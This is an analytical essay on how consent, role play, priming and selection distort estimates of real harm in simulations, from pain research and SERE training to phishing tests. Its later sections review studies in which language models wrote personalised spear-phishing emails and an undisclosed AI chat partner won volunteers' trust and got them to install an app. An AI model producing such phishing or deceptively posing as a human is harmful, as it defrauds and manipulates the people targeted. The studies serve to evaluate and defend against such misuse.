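In 1966 a team that included Beecher published *An Experimental Pain Method Sensitive to Morphine in Man*. They put a tourniquet on a volunteer's arm and had the volunteer squeeze a hand exerciser, which produced an ache that built up over many minutes. Morphine relieved this pain. These people were also laboratory volunteers, so volunteering alone cannot explain why the usual methods Beecher had referred to failed. A slow, deep ache seems to resemble pain from illness more than a brief sting does. Later researchers therefore had reason to ask which laboratory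 method suits which kind of clinical pain, rather than dismiss laboratory pain altogether.

Research on control over pain has a similar problem with duration. *The role of expectations, control and reward in the development of pain persistence* (2023) reviews evidence that perceived control affects how much pain people tolerate and how well they cope with pain that resists treatment. But most of the experiments use short-term pain, and people with chronic pain typically can't control it. Laboratory evidence is therefore scarcest for long-lasting, uncontrollable pain, which is the kind most relevant to an evaluator interested in severe harm.

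Even with short-term pain, control doesn't help everyone. In a small brain-imaging study, *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Modulation of Pain and Anxiety* (2014), control had no robust effect on pain overall. Some participants felt slightly less pain when they had control, and others felt more. Controlling their own pain may burden some people, for example if they worry about making the wrong choice.

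Diary studies avoid an artificial setting but don't control any conditions. For *Stress Characteristics and Their Associations With Pain Intensity* (2026), people repeatedly recorded their stress and pain in daily life. Their pain was 0.04 points higher when they felt one point less in control than was usual for them, and 0.26 points higher when their stress was one point more intense than usual. The link with control is therefore small, and pain may itself make people feel less in control.

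### Not knowing what comes next

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) tested whether uncertainty is itself stressful. Volunteers learned which images were likely to precede an electric shock, and the researchers used a model of learning to estimate how uncertain each person was at each moment.

The important quantity is what they call irreducible uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty that remains even when someone knows the odds. Suppose the chance of a shock is *p*. A common way to express this uncertainty, in units called bits, is:

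uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The uncertainty about a shock is 1 bit when its chance is 50 percent, 0.47 bits when its chance is 90 percent, and zero when it is certain. De Berker and colleagues found that people's self-reported stress, pupil size and sweating all rose and fell with irreducible uncertainty. By this account, a 50 percent chance of a shock can be more stressful than a 90 percent chance.

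The result supports one part of the causal argument. A person waiting to hear whether the bank will return their savings may face roughly even odds for weeks. An evaluator can reproduce some uncertainty with consenting volunteers, for instance by not telling them when a fake scam message will arrive. Making them doubt that they will be all right in the end is much harder, because they have usually been assured that they will be.

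It is less clear how far the finding extends from shocks to lost savings, because the volunteers were waiting for the next shock in a session they knew would end. In the 2026 diary study, unpredictable stress had no significant association with pain, which is a reason not to assume that uncertainty makes every kind of harm worse. That result doesn't contradict the experiment, since pain is a different outcome and people's ratings of their own day are a cruder measure of uncertainty than known odds.

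### Support from other people

Evidence about social support comes mainly from people who lived through real trauma, because researchers cannot randomly assign people friends to turn to. Most of it concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which symptoms such as intrusive memories and constant watchfulness persist after a frightening event.

The standard reference is *Meta-Analysis of Risk Factors for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Trauma-Exposed Adults* (2000), in which Chris Brewin, Bernice Andrews and John Valentine pooled the results of many studies to examine 14 possible risk factors. Lack of social support had the strongest relationship with PTSD, with an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the severity of the trauma. A correlation of 0.40 means that differences in support statistically account for about 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the variation in PTSD.

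If support caused all of that difference, a simulation could copy the frightening event closely and still miss much of the harm. But a correlation can also arise because people with severe symptoms withdraw from their friends, or because poverty both isolates people and makes recovery harder.

Newer reviews also link social support to milder PTSD, but they do not establish the cause. *Associations between constructs related to social relationships and mental health conditions* (2023) brings together seven reviews on the subject. Separate meta-analyses of military veterans, the general adult population and people who had suffered betrayal trauma each found a moderate association between greater support and milder symptoms. The evidence on children is less consistent. One meta-analysis of four studies found a medium-to-large effect, while a more recent one found a small effect. Most of the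 underlying studies measured support and symptoms at the same time, so they cannot establish which came first.

Following people over time helps somewhat. *Sources of Social Support and Trauma Recovery* (2024) assessed people four times in the year after a trauma and compared each person with their own usual level of support and symptoms. This rules out stable differences between people, such as a lifelong habit of keeping to oneself, as an explanation. People whose symptoms were worse than usual at the second assessment had less support by the third. People who had more support than usual at the third had milder symptoms by the fourth. Symptoms therefore seem to reduce support midway through the year, and support seems to help recovery towards the end. However, the study is observational, so another change during the year, such as losing a job, could have affected both.

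AI evaluators also can't easily apply the size of these effects to their own studies. Support in this research mostly means help, or the feeling that help is available, from people in someone's own life. Someone who consents to a study gets a research team's telephone number and a debriefing. These may greatly comfort a volunteer who feels foolish about clicking on a link, but an evaluator shouldn't use a correlation of 0.40 to calculate how much they reduce harm. They also help only with problems the study causes, so a volunteer who has no friends to turn to still has none during the study.

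### Survival training as legal evidence

In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers relied on a consented simulation to argue that real treatment would be safe. The simulation was the American military's Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) training, which prepares personnel for capture by exposing them to some of what they might suffer as prisoners. The department was advising the CIA on whether interrogators could use methods taken from this training without breaking the federal law against torture. One issue was mental suffering, which the law counts as severe only if it involves "prolonged mental harm".

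Jay Bybee, the Justice Department official who signed the 2002 memo, argued that the methods would not cause such harm. NPR's *Psychologists Dispute Claim In Interrogation Memos*, published after the government released the documents in 2009, describes his main evidence, which was that more than 26,000 people had gone through the training and very few had suffered psychological ill effects. According to the memo, the programme had withdrawn 0.14 percent of them for psychological reasons, which is fewer than 40 people.

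With so many trainees, chance is a minor source of error, and a standard calculation puts the true rate of such withdrawals between about 0.1 and 0.2 percent. But that estimate applies only to people like these trainees, and adding more trainees would not change that. Withdrawal from a course is also a poor proxy for lasting mental harm, because someone can finish the course and develop symptoms months later.

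Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged much of the problem in a memo of 10 May 2005, *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques*. They wrote that trainees are "in a very different situation from detainees undergoing interrogation". Trainees know they are in a training programme, and the lawyers presumed that they also expect it to be short and have assurances that it will not significantly harm them.

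That passage nearly states the causal argument, and the lawyers called the difference an important limitation. They still drew on the trainees' experience and concluded that each method, used separately and within specified limits, would not violate the torture statute.

They also relied on safeguards that the CIA had described to them. Medical and psychological staff were to examine detainees beforehand and monitor them throughout, and anyone on the scene could step in if a method appeared to be misused or a detainee's health made it unsafe. These rules may have reduced some risks, but they gave the power to stop to the staff, not to the detainee. Interrogators would also stop if they judged that a detainee was consistently giving accurate information. Otherwise they could continue for up to 30 days before needing further approval from headquarters.

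Researchers who had studied the trainees told NPR that the comparison with detainees was "scientifically inappropriate". Gary Hazlett, who had spent years studying stress in these programmes, said that trainees could say no and stop the process at any point, while detainees could not. Several other scientists told NPR the same but declined to speak on the record.

NPR adds that dozens of studies link a perceived lack of control during trauma to a higher risk of PTSD and depression. The people who felt powerless may also have suffered worse events, so these studies do not isolate the effect of control. The laboratory experiments isolate it, but they involve mild stress and show clearer effects on helplessness than on mood. Neither kind of research could have shown the Justice Department how much more harm detainees would suffer than trainees. But Bybee's argument depended on the difference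 being small, and the trainee figures provided no evidence that it was.

If many trainees had developed lasting disorders despite their control and the assurances they were given, the lawyers would have had good reason to expect at least as much harm to detainees, who had neither. A low rate among trainees is weaker evidence that detainees would be safe, because those protections may be why it was low.

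## Role play, warnings and unannounced tests in phishing research

Phishing researchers can compare how people respond to simulated and apparently real risks, because they can stop a fake attack before it harms anyone. They can show the same suspicious website to people whose own money seems to be at risk and to people playing a role, and count how many in each group enter a password. Nobody could ethically give trainees and detainees the same treatment to see how much the trainees' assurances protected them.

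### Three clues that something is wrong

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, reported the first test of whether people playing a role protect a password as carefully as they protect their own. They recruited 67 customers of a single bank through flyers around the Harvard campus and paid them $25 each. Most were students, none of them in computer science or engineering. Each participant sat alone with a laptop and did five small tasks on the bank's website, such as finding the date of the last statement.

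Nineteen participants played a doctor catching up on banking errands on a Sunday and logged in to a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor but read an extra paragraph about how much the doctor wanted to keep the password safe. The remaining 28 used their own accounts. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about password behaviour.

During the last three tasks, the researchers made the login page look increasingly suspicious. They first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, "https" and the padlock icon. At the next login they also removed the security image, a picture each customer had chosen in advance. The bank told customers not to enter a password unless they saw their picture, but participants now saw only a notice about an upgrade. At the last login, a full-page browser warning recommended closing the site, although participants could click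 past it. The passwords were never in danger, because a program on the laptop kept the real connection encrypted and did not record what people typed. The researchers' rule was to deceive people only by making them feel less safe than they were.

The table gives the number of people who entered their password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose response they could not verify.

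| Group | Padlock and "https" missing | Security image missing | Browser warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a doctor | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Playing a security-minded doctor | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Using their own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords when the security image was missing. An evaluator who had tested only role players would have reached nearly the same conclusion, that the image protects very few customers.

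Role play mattered more when the clue was hard to miss. Of all the role players, 63 percent clicked past the browser warning and logged in, compared with 36 percent of people using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues scored each participant by how many clues they ignored before first refusing to log in, and the role players together ignored significantly more (p = 0.037). But the difference was not significant when only the ordinary role players were compared with people using their own accounts (p = 0.184). The overall result depends on the people playing the security-minded doctor, who were the least careful group.

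The result is also sensitive to three account holders whom the researchers left out at the last step. These people reported entering their passwords after the warning, but the laptop had no record of it. The share of account holders who logged in is 32 percent if these three held back and 44 percent if they did not. With the higher figure, the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.1. The experiment is therefore reasonable but not strong evidence that role play makes people less careful, and it gives only a rough idea of how much.

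An earlier experiment by Whalen and Inkpen, as described by Schechter and colleagues, suggests why role play might have this effect. The researchers gave people invented credit card details and asked them to treat these as their own. Many never looked for signs that a page was safe unless they were told to behave securely, because the details were not really theirs.

Schechter and colleagues still consider role play useful for comparing security measures, as long as every group plays the same scenario. Such comparisons would be fair if role play weakened every measure about equally. In their own experiment, though, role players and account holders behaved identically when the padlock disappeared but differed by about 26 percentage points when the browser warning appeared. A role-play study comparing a subtle safeguard with an obvious one could therefore understate the advantage of the obvious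 one.

### Who refused, and why others went along

Three people who answered the flyers refused to sign the consent form because they did not want to reveal private banking data. This is selection by consent, and we can roughly estimate how much it could have mattered. If all three had used their own accounts and withheld their passwords when the image vanished, the share of participants who entered their passwords would have been 82 percent (23 of 28) instead of 92 percent.

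In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Andrew Patrick suggested that five more people, who said they had forgotten their login details, might have been making an excuse. If they are counted as well, 70 percent (23 of 33) ignored the missing image. A reader who worked with one of the researchers replied that people forget passwords all the time, and that people who worry about privacy don't necessarily check security images. Most customers ignored the missing image on any of these assumptions. But the calculation can't include people who saw a flyer and didn't sign up because they didn't want to do their banking on a researcher's laptop.

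Patrick was more concerned about the people who stayed, because volunteers try to work out what an experiment is for and then help it succeed. Psychologists call the cues they respond to demand characteristics. Volunteers also concentrate hard on the task and defer to the researcher. In this study, they had answered a flyer about improving online banking, sat in a university classroom and received their tasks one sheet at a time. Refusing to log in meant failing a task. They could have stopped and kept the $25, but Patrick argues that this does not remove the wish to be a good participant. The clues also became gradually more alarming, and people may accept a risk in stages that they would refuse all at once. Patrick therefore expects people to heed such warnings more often in ordinary life than they did in the study.

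Patrick does not estimate the size of this effect. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge some of the same influences, such as the safe feel of a university, but also list some that could make participants more cautious than real customers. People may be more careful when they know someone is observing them, and a customer with a bill due today has more reason to press on than a volunteer looking up a date. The objection also applies to all three groups, so it casts more doubt on the 92 percent figure than on the difference between role players and account holders.

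Criminals pose as bosses and banks to exploit deference, so deference is not purely an effect of the laboratory. But the volunteers had good reason to believe that a university would not let anyone rob them. The assurances that came with informed consent seemed to make a bad experience milder in Gardner's noise experiment, and similar assurances may have made people less careful here. The same consent procedure could lead an evaluator to overstate how often people fall for an attack and understate how much it hurts them.

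Patrick proposes disguising the test better. Researchers could ask people to prepare an investment plan, which would require them to look up their bank balance along the way, and could tamper with a single login. Anyone who preferred not to log in would then count as a result instead of a dropout. This design would require more deception, and also a larger sample because each person supplies only one observation.

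### Telling people what the test is about

Researchers can also make people unusually careful by priming them, which means alerting them to a danger by revealing what the study is about or letting them guess. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role play, and told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

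A warning could produce that result simply by making people suspicious of everything, or it could make them better at telling the two kinds of email apart. A standard measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d prime"), separates these possibilities:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails flagged) − z(share of genuine emails flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose someone flags 60 percent of phishing emails and 20 percent of genuine ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If a warning raises these figures to 80 percent and 40 percent, d′ is still about 1.1, because the person has only become more suspicious. If the warning instead raises only the first figure, to 80 percent, d′ increases to about 1.7.

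Parsons and colleagues found that informed participants were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not just more suspicious. This makes other phishing studies harder to interpret. General suspicion would show up as a large number of rejected genuine emails, but better discrimination looks the same in the results as a natural skill at spotting phishing. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) conclude in *The design of phishing studies*, their journal article on the experiment, that priming limits how far the findings of such studies generalise.

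Everyone in this experiment was playing a role, so the result shows how priming affects role players. But Schechter and colleagues gave some of their role players a reason to think about security, and those participants were no more careful than the others. The groups were small, so chance may explain the difference between the experiments. It may also be due to what participants were told. The banking participants learned what an imaginary doctor cared about, whereas Parsons and colleagues told people what the researchers were measuring. If volunteers want to be good participants, as Patrick argues, someone who learns that the study is about recognising phishing will try hard to recognise it.

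Role play and priming tend to push results in opposite directions. Mistakes in role play have no personal consequences, so people take less care and attacks look more successful. Priming alerts people to the danger, so attacks look less successful. Many studies do both, for example by asking people to sort an invented office worker's emails into safe and dangerous. Suppose that 20 percent of workers would fall for a certain email in ordinary life, that role play alone would raise this to 30 percent, and that priming alone would reduce it to 10 percent. A study that combined the two might report almost any figure in between. It could even arrive at 20 percent by accident, and researchers couldn't tell from its data that the two effects had cancelled out.

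Priming could also distort a ranking of attacks. A primed participant who starts to check senders' addresses will catch an email from a misspelled address but not one from a colleague's hijacked account. If evaluators compared two AI models with primed participants, the model that made visible mistakes would look safer than it is against people who don't expect a test.

### Fake phishing in real inboxes

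Researchers can avoid both problems by sending fake phishing messages to people's own inboxes without warning. Schechter and colleagues describe an early example, in which Jagatic and colleagues emailed university students without asking them first. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72 percent responded, compared with 16 percent when it came from an unknown address. Many of the students later said they felt angry and violated.

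Employers now run such tests routinely. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned employees to a lecture-style course, the same course followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each employee then received one of 19 fake phishing emails. Security staff had rated the emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that counts an email as harder to detect if it has few visible errors and fits the recipient's normal work.

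Overall, 10.4 percent of employees clicked. Training made no significant difference, with 10.5 percent of trained employees clicking compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained group. The rate was 7.0 percent for easy emails, 8.7 percent for medium ones and 15.0 percent for hard ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on which emails the testers send. Rozema and Davis point out that a company could meet a target of about 2 percent by sending easy emails, without becoming any safer.

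The comparison between easy and hard emails is more informative than the overall rate. Employees did not volunteer for a study of phishing, and the researchers assigned the emails at random, so selection by consent and differences between recipients are unlikely to explain the gap in click rates. The size of the gap is less certain, because security software sometimes opens links automatically, which the system records as clicks. If these false clicks added 3 percentage points to every rate, the true rates would be 4 percent for easy emails and 12 percent for hard ones, a threefold difference instead of a twofold one.

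Some priming remains in these tests. The company tells new employees that periodic phishing tests are a condition of employment, and most of the staff had recently taken a course on the subject. They knew that tests happened, though not when one would come or what it would look like.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.47 percent of the emails. In the campaigns that also recorded whether people submitted login details, 2.99 percent did. Submitting login details is closer to harm than clicking, but only some campaigns recorded it, so dividing the second rate by the first would not give the share of clickers who submitted their details.

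Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Stable differences between people can produce this pattern even if clicking once does not make anyone more likely to click again. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees always have a 40 percent chance of clicking, and the other 800 always have a 5 percent chance. About 120 people would click on the first email, including 80 from the click-prone group. About 28 percent of those 120 would click on the next email, compared with 10 percent of everyone else.

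Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate lasting differences between employees from the effect of clicking itself. They conclude that the lasting differences explain most repeat clicking, and that a click raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. An average click rate therefore hides a group at much higher risk. A workplace test reaches these employees, but a study with volunteers might miss many of them.

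### Volunteers and non-volunteers in one hospital

A study at a hospital in Norway allows an unusual comparison between people who took part and people who ignored the invitation. For *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026) invited about 830 staff to complete a security questionnaire. Half of the invitations led to a version with a message meant to make people notice any conflict between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Only 82 people completed either version. The researchers then sent a simulated phishing email about a current geopolitical crisis to all staff with a working address.

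Of the people who had completed the questionnaire without the message, 65 percent (22 of 34) clicked, compared with 44 percent (14 of 32) of those who had read the message and 53 percent (396 of 753) of staff who had not completed the questionnaire. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The randomised comparison, between people with and without the message, is compatible with anything from a 45-point reduction in clicking to a 3-point increase, so it does not establish whether the message helped.

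Overall, 55 percent of the people who completed a questionnaire clicked, compared with 53 percent of those who did not complete one. This is only weak evidence against a large selection effect in this hospital, because the comparison included just 66 volunteers, half of them had read the message, and all of them had just answered questions about security. Answering those questions may have made them more alert and hidden a tendency to click more than their colleagues.

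The hospital's click rate was about five times that of the financial technology company, but its staff were not necessarily five times as easy to deceive, because they received a different email. They would not normally have received it, since the hospital's mail filter flagged it as spam during a trial run and the researchers then arranged for the system to let it through. In the formula for expected harm, the 53 percent is an estimate of how many people act once an attack reaches them. To estimate how many staff a criminal could deceive with the same email, an evaluator would have to multiply that percentage by the chance of the email getting past the filter, which was probably low.

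### After the click

Workplace tests usually end with a page of advice about phishing, so they don't measure any loss that a real attack would have caused. Rozema and Davis cite real attacks in 2022 and 2023 in which criminals compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. The attacks cost one of those organisations, MGM Resorts, an estimated $100 million.

In a workplace, the loss also depends on what colleagues do. Rozema and Davis examined 17 fake emails that had drawn at least one click and at least one report to the security team. For nine of them, the first report arrived before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A security team that reacted quickly could therefore have blocked some real attacks before anyone clicked. But the test did not include the team's reaction, and nobody knows how often the team would have reacted quickly enough.

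People who have already clicked on a phishing link could also limit the damage by telling someone. For *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (2023), Verena Distler watched 14 employees of a European university at their desks through a webcam. They had volunteered for a study of how people use technology at work and did not know it was about phishing. After 55 minutes, each received an email that appeared to come from a supervisor or senior researcher and asked them to check that they could log in to a website.

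Four of the 14 participants clicked. Distler did not intend this as an estimate of a click rate, and the sample is far too small for one. In interviews afterwards, those who clicked described feeling shocked, ashamed and angry with themselves, and three of them had clicked almost automatically. Seven of the ten people who did not click reported the email to the IT department, but none of the four who clicked reported it or told anyone. One had considered using the button for reporting phishing, but thought it would "look a bit guilty" after clicking.

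If victims of real attacks stay silent for the same reason, their employers have less time to limit the damage. The study cannot establish that real victims do this. The page that opened after the click told participants about phishing, and the university regularly ran phishing tests, so they had good reason to think there was nothing left to report. Distler also returned for the interview five minutes after the email arrived. Someone who believed they had exposed the university's data might have called for help within the hour or hidden the mistake for weeks.

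The lack of a real loss may also affect how people behave in the next test. Hydari and colleagues found that a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 8.0 percentage points among employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the advice page, and by 6.9 points among those who closed it within 10 seconds or left it open until it timed out. They suggest that a friendly page with no penalty can teach people that clicking is safe. This is plausible, but employees chose how long to spend on the page, and those who read it may have differed from those who didn't. The university also never imposed a real penalty for comparison. Still, an evaluator who repeatedly exposes people to harmless attacks should not assume that they respond to the tenth as they would to the first, or as they would if they had lost money the previous time.

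Employers also avoid some of the messages that criminals use. Rozema and Davis, in consultation with the company's management, excluded highly distressing scenarios such as a family emergency. That was a reasonable way to protect staff, but it means the measured rate does not cover attacks that work by frightening people. A volunteer's sense of safety might matter most for these attacks, so the unannounced tests cannot make up for this weakness in studies with volunteers.

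### What employees object to

Unannounced tests can themselves do harm. In 2020, after years of layoffs and pay cuts, the American newspaper company Tribune Publishing sent staff a simulated phishing email that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. Employees were furious, and the test caused a public scandal. One of Distler's participants felt so ashamed and stupid after clicking on an earlier test email that they did not even tell their husband.

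In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* (2025), Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues discuss the Tribune case and try to separate the features of phishing tests that people dislike. They asked 793 UK residents to imagine that their employer was planning a phishing test and to rate it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). Each person read one of 16 versions, which differed in whether employees had agreed beforehand to take part, whether the email promised a pay rise, and what happened to people who clicked.

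The average rating was 5.4, but the most common answers were at the two ends of the scale. Prior consent raised the rating by 0.9 points, and a promise of more money lowered it by about 0.5. The employer's treatment of people who clicked mattered more. Compared with no consequences, an interview lowered the rating by 1.6 points and dismissal by 3.4, while compulsory training made no significant difference. People therefore seem to object more to serious punishment for falling for the trick than to the trick itself, and consent would offset only about a quarter of the effect of dismissal.

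Schwab and colleagues used role play to obtain these answers, so the results have the same weakness as the imaginary bank accounts. The participants were judging an invented plan and could not lose their jobs. Only 179 of them had been through a phishing test at work. A false promise of money lowered ratings by half a point in the experiment, which seems mild next to the anger at Tribune Publishing, where people had recently lost pay. Schwab and colleagues expect the effect of such a promise to depend on the organisation's circumstances.

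The researchers also asked participants how likely they would be to click on a link that they knew was part of their employer's test. Most said very unlikely, and their answers did not differ significantly with consent, the promise of money or the consequences. But 11 people gave protest as a reason to click, and nine gave curiosity. In a workplace test, such clicks would count as successful deception. The survey can't establish how common these clicks are, since people may not admit to them and may feel differently when a real employer has tricked them.

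Schwab and colleagues recommend that employers obtain informed consent before these tests. Doing so brings back selection, because some employees will refuse, and priming, because those who agree will expect an attack. An employer could reduce the priming by asking months in advance, so that few people are still on their guard when the email arrives. The financial technology company already tells employees about its tests when they join, but it does not ask for their consent, and they cannot decline to take part.

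## AI-written scams tested on volunteers

Employers can send fake phishing emails to their staff without asking first, but researchers testing how well AI-written scams work usually have to recruit volunteers. The volunteers hear something about the study before the first message arrives. Some teams have told them to expect marketing emails, some that they would be getting to know strangers online, and some that every message was a scam. These explanations affect what researchers can infer about real victims from a click or a download.

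### Recruits who expected marketing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested personalized phishing, using chatbots that their developers have long since replaced. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and university email lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. At sign-up, the recruits gave their affiliation and field of work, which the researchers said they would use to send targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or say they would record clicks.

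The researchers randomly assigned the recruits to four groups and sent each person one email. The control group received a reworked spam email about a $320 research workshop. Human experts wrote the second group's email, which invited students from any discipline to become research assistants. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email. The tool worked alone for one of these groups, and a researcher could correct its work for the other.

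The table gives the click rates. The counts follow from the percentages the researchers published, and the last column gives 95 percent Wilson intervals.

| Group | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the AI performed on par with the human experts. But with groups this small, the AI's true rate could be almost 30 percentage points above or below the experts'. Also, in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link accidentally extended over the last 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.12), but if the oversized link attracted clicks, the experts would have done worse without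 it.

The control group's much lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the control email differed from the others in more than who wrote it. It asked for money, whereas the experts' email offered research work. It also advertised a workshop starting in February 2024, while the published examples from other groups have deadlines in November 2024. If everyone received their email at about the same time, the control email was selling places at a workshop that had already finished.

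Signing up for the study could have raised the click rates. Someone who has agreed to receive targeted marketing emails has an innocent explanation for a message from a stranger who knows their field. Some recruits may even have thought that opening the link was part of earning the gift card. The instructions may therefore have made a suspicious email easier to excuse, whereas those in the studies that primed people made one easier to recognise.

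The recruits also helped the attacker directly by supplying their affiliation and field. The AI tool started its search with these details, which made it easy to find the right person even if they had a common name. The researchers judged that the tool found accurate and useful information in 88 percent of cases. A criminal who started with only a list of names might do worse.

It is also unclear to what extent clicking a link in this experiment was a mistake. Heiding and colleagues point out that only the sender's intentions distinguish a high-quality phishing email from a legitimate one. A student who wants a research job and opens a list of research projects has not been especially careless. A criminal would need another step to do any harm, such as a fake login page, and the experiment didn't include one.

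Only 60 of the 101 recruits were active, which the researchers defined as clicking or claiming the reward within a week. They suggest that some of the others may not check their email regularly, in which case the click rate among people who saw the message would be higher. Of the active recruits, 44 clicked, or 73 percent. But that figure is probably too high, because clicking itself counted as activity. Someone who read the email, deleted it and never claimed the $5 would count as inactive.

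### Older volunteers in a study on emails

The click rates in the California study were much lower, at 11 percent per volunteer (95 percent interval 6.5 to 18.4 percent) and 4.5 percent per email (2.6 to 7.7 percent). The interval per email is approximate because it treats the emails as independent, though some volunteers received as many as three. The 12 volunteers who clicked each did so on only one email. The page that opened told them about the study, so they already knew about the trick when any later email arrived.

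The 2024 recruits received one email each, so the 2025 rate per email is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the fully automated emails of 2024 were 12 times as likely to get a click as the AI-written emails of 2025. Almost everything differed between the two studies, not just the participants' ages and the year, so the data don't support concluding that older people are much harder to deceive than students, or that AI phishing became less effective in a year. For example, the AI wrote to each person about their own work in 2024, while the 2025 volunteers received emails from shared templates, such as an offer of free coffee.

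The 2024 control email may be a closer match, since it was also largely impersonal. Its 12 percent click rate has such a wide interval that it isn't clearly different from 4.5 percent. Personal details or more attractive offers could therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has tested this by sending both kinds of email to the same population.

The two groups had also been told different things about what to expect. People who hear that a study is about emails may become warier of them, as Heiding and Lermen suspect their own volunteers did, while people told they will receive marketing have a reason to expect offers from strangers. Enrolment could therefore plausibly have lowered the rate in one study and raised it in the other.

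Even moderate effects of this kind could make two identical populations look very different. Suppose 25 percent of people would click on an email if they had never joined a study. If enrolment doubled the odds of clicking in one study and halved them in another, the recorded click rates would be 40 percent and 14 percent. A team could measure this effect by randomly varying what it tells people at sign-up and then sending everyone the same email. Neither team did this, so we can't correct either rate for the effect of enrolment.

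### A week of messages from two strangers

In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months and then steers them towards a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, a person and a language model. The model had an invented biography, paused before replying and made deliberate typing errors. The participants did not know that one partner was an AI.

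The researchers told participants that the study was about online communication and relationship-building. They asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and offered a modest payment for completing the week and a final survey. Participants could leave at any time and had the lead researcher's contact details. In their first messages, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team.

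On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to download and try a harmless phone app. The researchers called doing so compliance. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46 percent) complied with the AI and four (18 percent) complied with the human. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard test for paired data gives p = 0.03. If one of them did not, p rises to 0.07.

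Gressel and colleagues used the app to represent the fake investment platforms that real scammers persuade people to install. But the request came on the last day of the study, from someone who had introduced themselves as a member of the study team. The AI's instructions for that day had it mention that the study was nearly over. A participant could reasonably have thought that trying the app was the final task. Nobody asked participants to invest money, and the app was available from an ordinary app store. The researchers say that the compliance rates reflect trust and do not predict financial loss.

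Both partners introduced themselves in the same way, so deference to the study team can't easily explain why the AI did better, but other differences might. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and each gave a different excuse. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many are trafficking victims who face violence if they miss their quotas. The experiment suggests that this AI was more persuasive than these staff members, but it doesn't show that the AI would outperform a criminal gang.

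The compliance rates also leave out the 10 of 32 participants who withdrew after beginning the main study, which the researchers attribute to time commitments or loss of interest and not to any harm. A scam fails if the target stops replying, so for some purposes these people belong in the calculation. If none of them would have complied with either partner, the rates would be 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the human. Applying even these rates to real scams assumes that people would start talking to a stranger without a researcher asking them to.

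Criminals also choose their targets differently. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that scammers look for people with money who seem lonely and trusting, and drop those who keep expressing doubts. In the volunteer study, the researchers sensibly screened participants for severe distress, but this may have excluded some of the people scammers would most like to find. The researchers suggest that more vulnerable people might be easier to deceive than their university sample. That would make the study's rates too low, whereas participants' trust in the study team would make them too high.

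The evidence about trust is better than the evidence about compliance. Participants filled in questionnaires about each partner before they learned that one was an AI, and gave the AI significantly higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007). Some became attached to it, even though they had consented to a study of relationships. One wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". However, the interviews suggest that winning trust is only part of a successful scam. Every insider said that senior staff take over to get the money, and the experiment did not test that stage.

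### Asking people to judge a scam

Personal details can make a scam more convincing but also more intrusive to test. In 2026, two teams asked people to judge AI-written messages instead of sending the messages to anyone's inbox.

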